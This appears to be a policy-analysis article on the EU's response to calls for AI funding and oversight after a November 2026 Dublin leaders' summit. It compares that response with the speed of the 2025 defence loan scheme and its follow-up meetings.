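The most prominent call for the EU to do more came on 18 November, when Yann LeCun, Philippe Aghion and the chief executives of Lovable and the artificial-voice company ElevenLabs asked it to reserve money for AI in its 2028–2034 budget, according to Euronews' *Europe’s AI leaders warn the window to compete is closing* (2026). LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Aghion is a French economist who shared the 2025 Nobel prize for work on innovation and growth.

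A reserved amount for AI would be harder to cut unnoticed in the final bargaining. AI has no separate share of the proposed Competitiveness Fund, so governments could reduce the total without saying they were cutting AI. But officials would have to decide what counts as AI. By 2034 almost every research project may use it, and applicants would have a strong reason to put "AI" in their project titles. A guaranteed minimum for computing power would probably be easier to check.

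Some of the signatories could also benefit from the money. Lovable and ElevenLabs are AI companies, and LeCun started one in Paris after leaving Meta. Aghion's commercial interest is less obvious, and his research gives him good reason to care about how governments support new technology.

Safety groups made their main requests before the summit, in an open letter from The Future Society and others calling for independent checks on AI companies and an international board. Costa spoke about supervision in general terms but did not answer these requests. Estonia and Finland also got no public answer to their narrower request for an EU response to serious incidents. This seems the larger omission, because the leaders could easily have asked the Commission to draft a plan.

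Sergey Lagodinsky had already complained in the Parliament that governments were late with work they had agreed to do. The Dublin announcements were mostly about new money and future meetings, so they did not address his complaint.

For several years, trade unions have wanted European rules on algorithms used to hire, monitor and dismiss workers, and in December 2025 the Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law. The announcements from Dublin included no such proposal. Jobs were on the leaders' programme, but the main discussion will wait until the Social Summit, while the investment plans go ahead.

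### Did the 2025 defence meeting lead to more?

The most favourable precedent for Dublin is Costa's February 2025 meeting on defence, which was also the first leaders' meeting devoted entirely to its subject. In *Remarks by President António Costa ahead of the Informal EU leaders’ retreat*, Costa asked the leaders which military capabilities to develop together, how to pay for them and how to strengthen partnerships with other countries.

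All three questions had at least a partial answer within a year. On 6 March the leaders listed priority areas, including air defence, drones, ammunition and military uses of AI. The €150 billion loan scheme became law in May, and by September the Commission had divided the whole amount among 19 countries that had asked for it. The EU signed defence partnerships with Britain and Canada, and Canada later negotiated better access to the loan-funded contracts in return for a payment. Similar talks with Britain failed over the price.

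The loans also came with a European preference, the kind of rule that Macron wants for AI. Generally, no more than 35% of the cost of a weapon's components may come from outside the EU, Ukraine and a few closely associated countries. The EU agreed on this defence rule in months, although ministers have argued for years about similar rules for other industries.

| | Defence | Competitiveness | AI |
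|---|---|---|---|
| Informal meeting | 3 February 2025 | 12 February 2026 | 13 November 2026 |
| Formal follow-up | 6 March 2025 | 19 March 2026 | None scheduled by early December |
| Time between them | 31 days | 35 days | – |
| First result | Priorities and support for a loan plan | Action plan with deadlines | – |

Three weeks after the Dublin summit, the only fixed date for AI was another informal discussion, 12 weeks after the summit. Within three weeks of the defence retreat, by contrast, Costa had called a special European Council to take decisions.

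Much of the difference comes from how the money is provided. The defence scheme lends to governments, so no country pays for another's weapons unless a borrower defaults. Germany could support the scheme without taking a loan. Grants for AI from the long-term budget redistribute money between countries, which makes them much harder to agree on.

The EU could in theory lend governments money for computing power in the same way. That might suit countries that pay more than the EU to borrow, such as Italy. It would be less useful for private data centres, since a government would be borrowing to buy services from a company that might fail. Ministers would also struggle to use the same emergency clause. The Parliament went to court over its use for the defence loans, and slow progress in AI looks less like an emergency than a war in a neighbouring country. Another sudden cut-off like the one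 in June would make the clause easier to justify.

Even in defence, a formal follow-up did not always mean a decision. The leaders discussed security informally in Copenhagen on 1 October 2025, and Costa promised that their formal meeting later that month would be "decision time". Afterwards he said they had delivered "on all fronts" (Costa, 2025), but on Ukraine's finances they had only promised to meet the country's needs, without settling how. They did not agree on a €90 billion loan until December, after a plan to use frozen Russian assets had failed.
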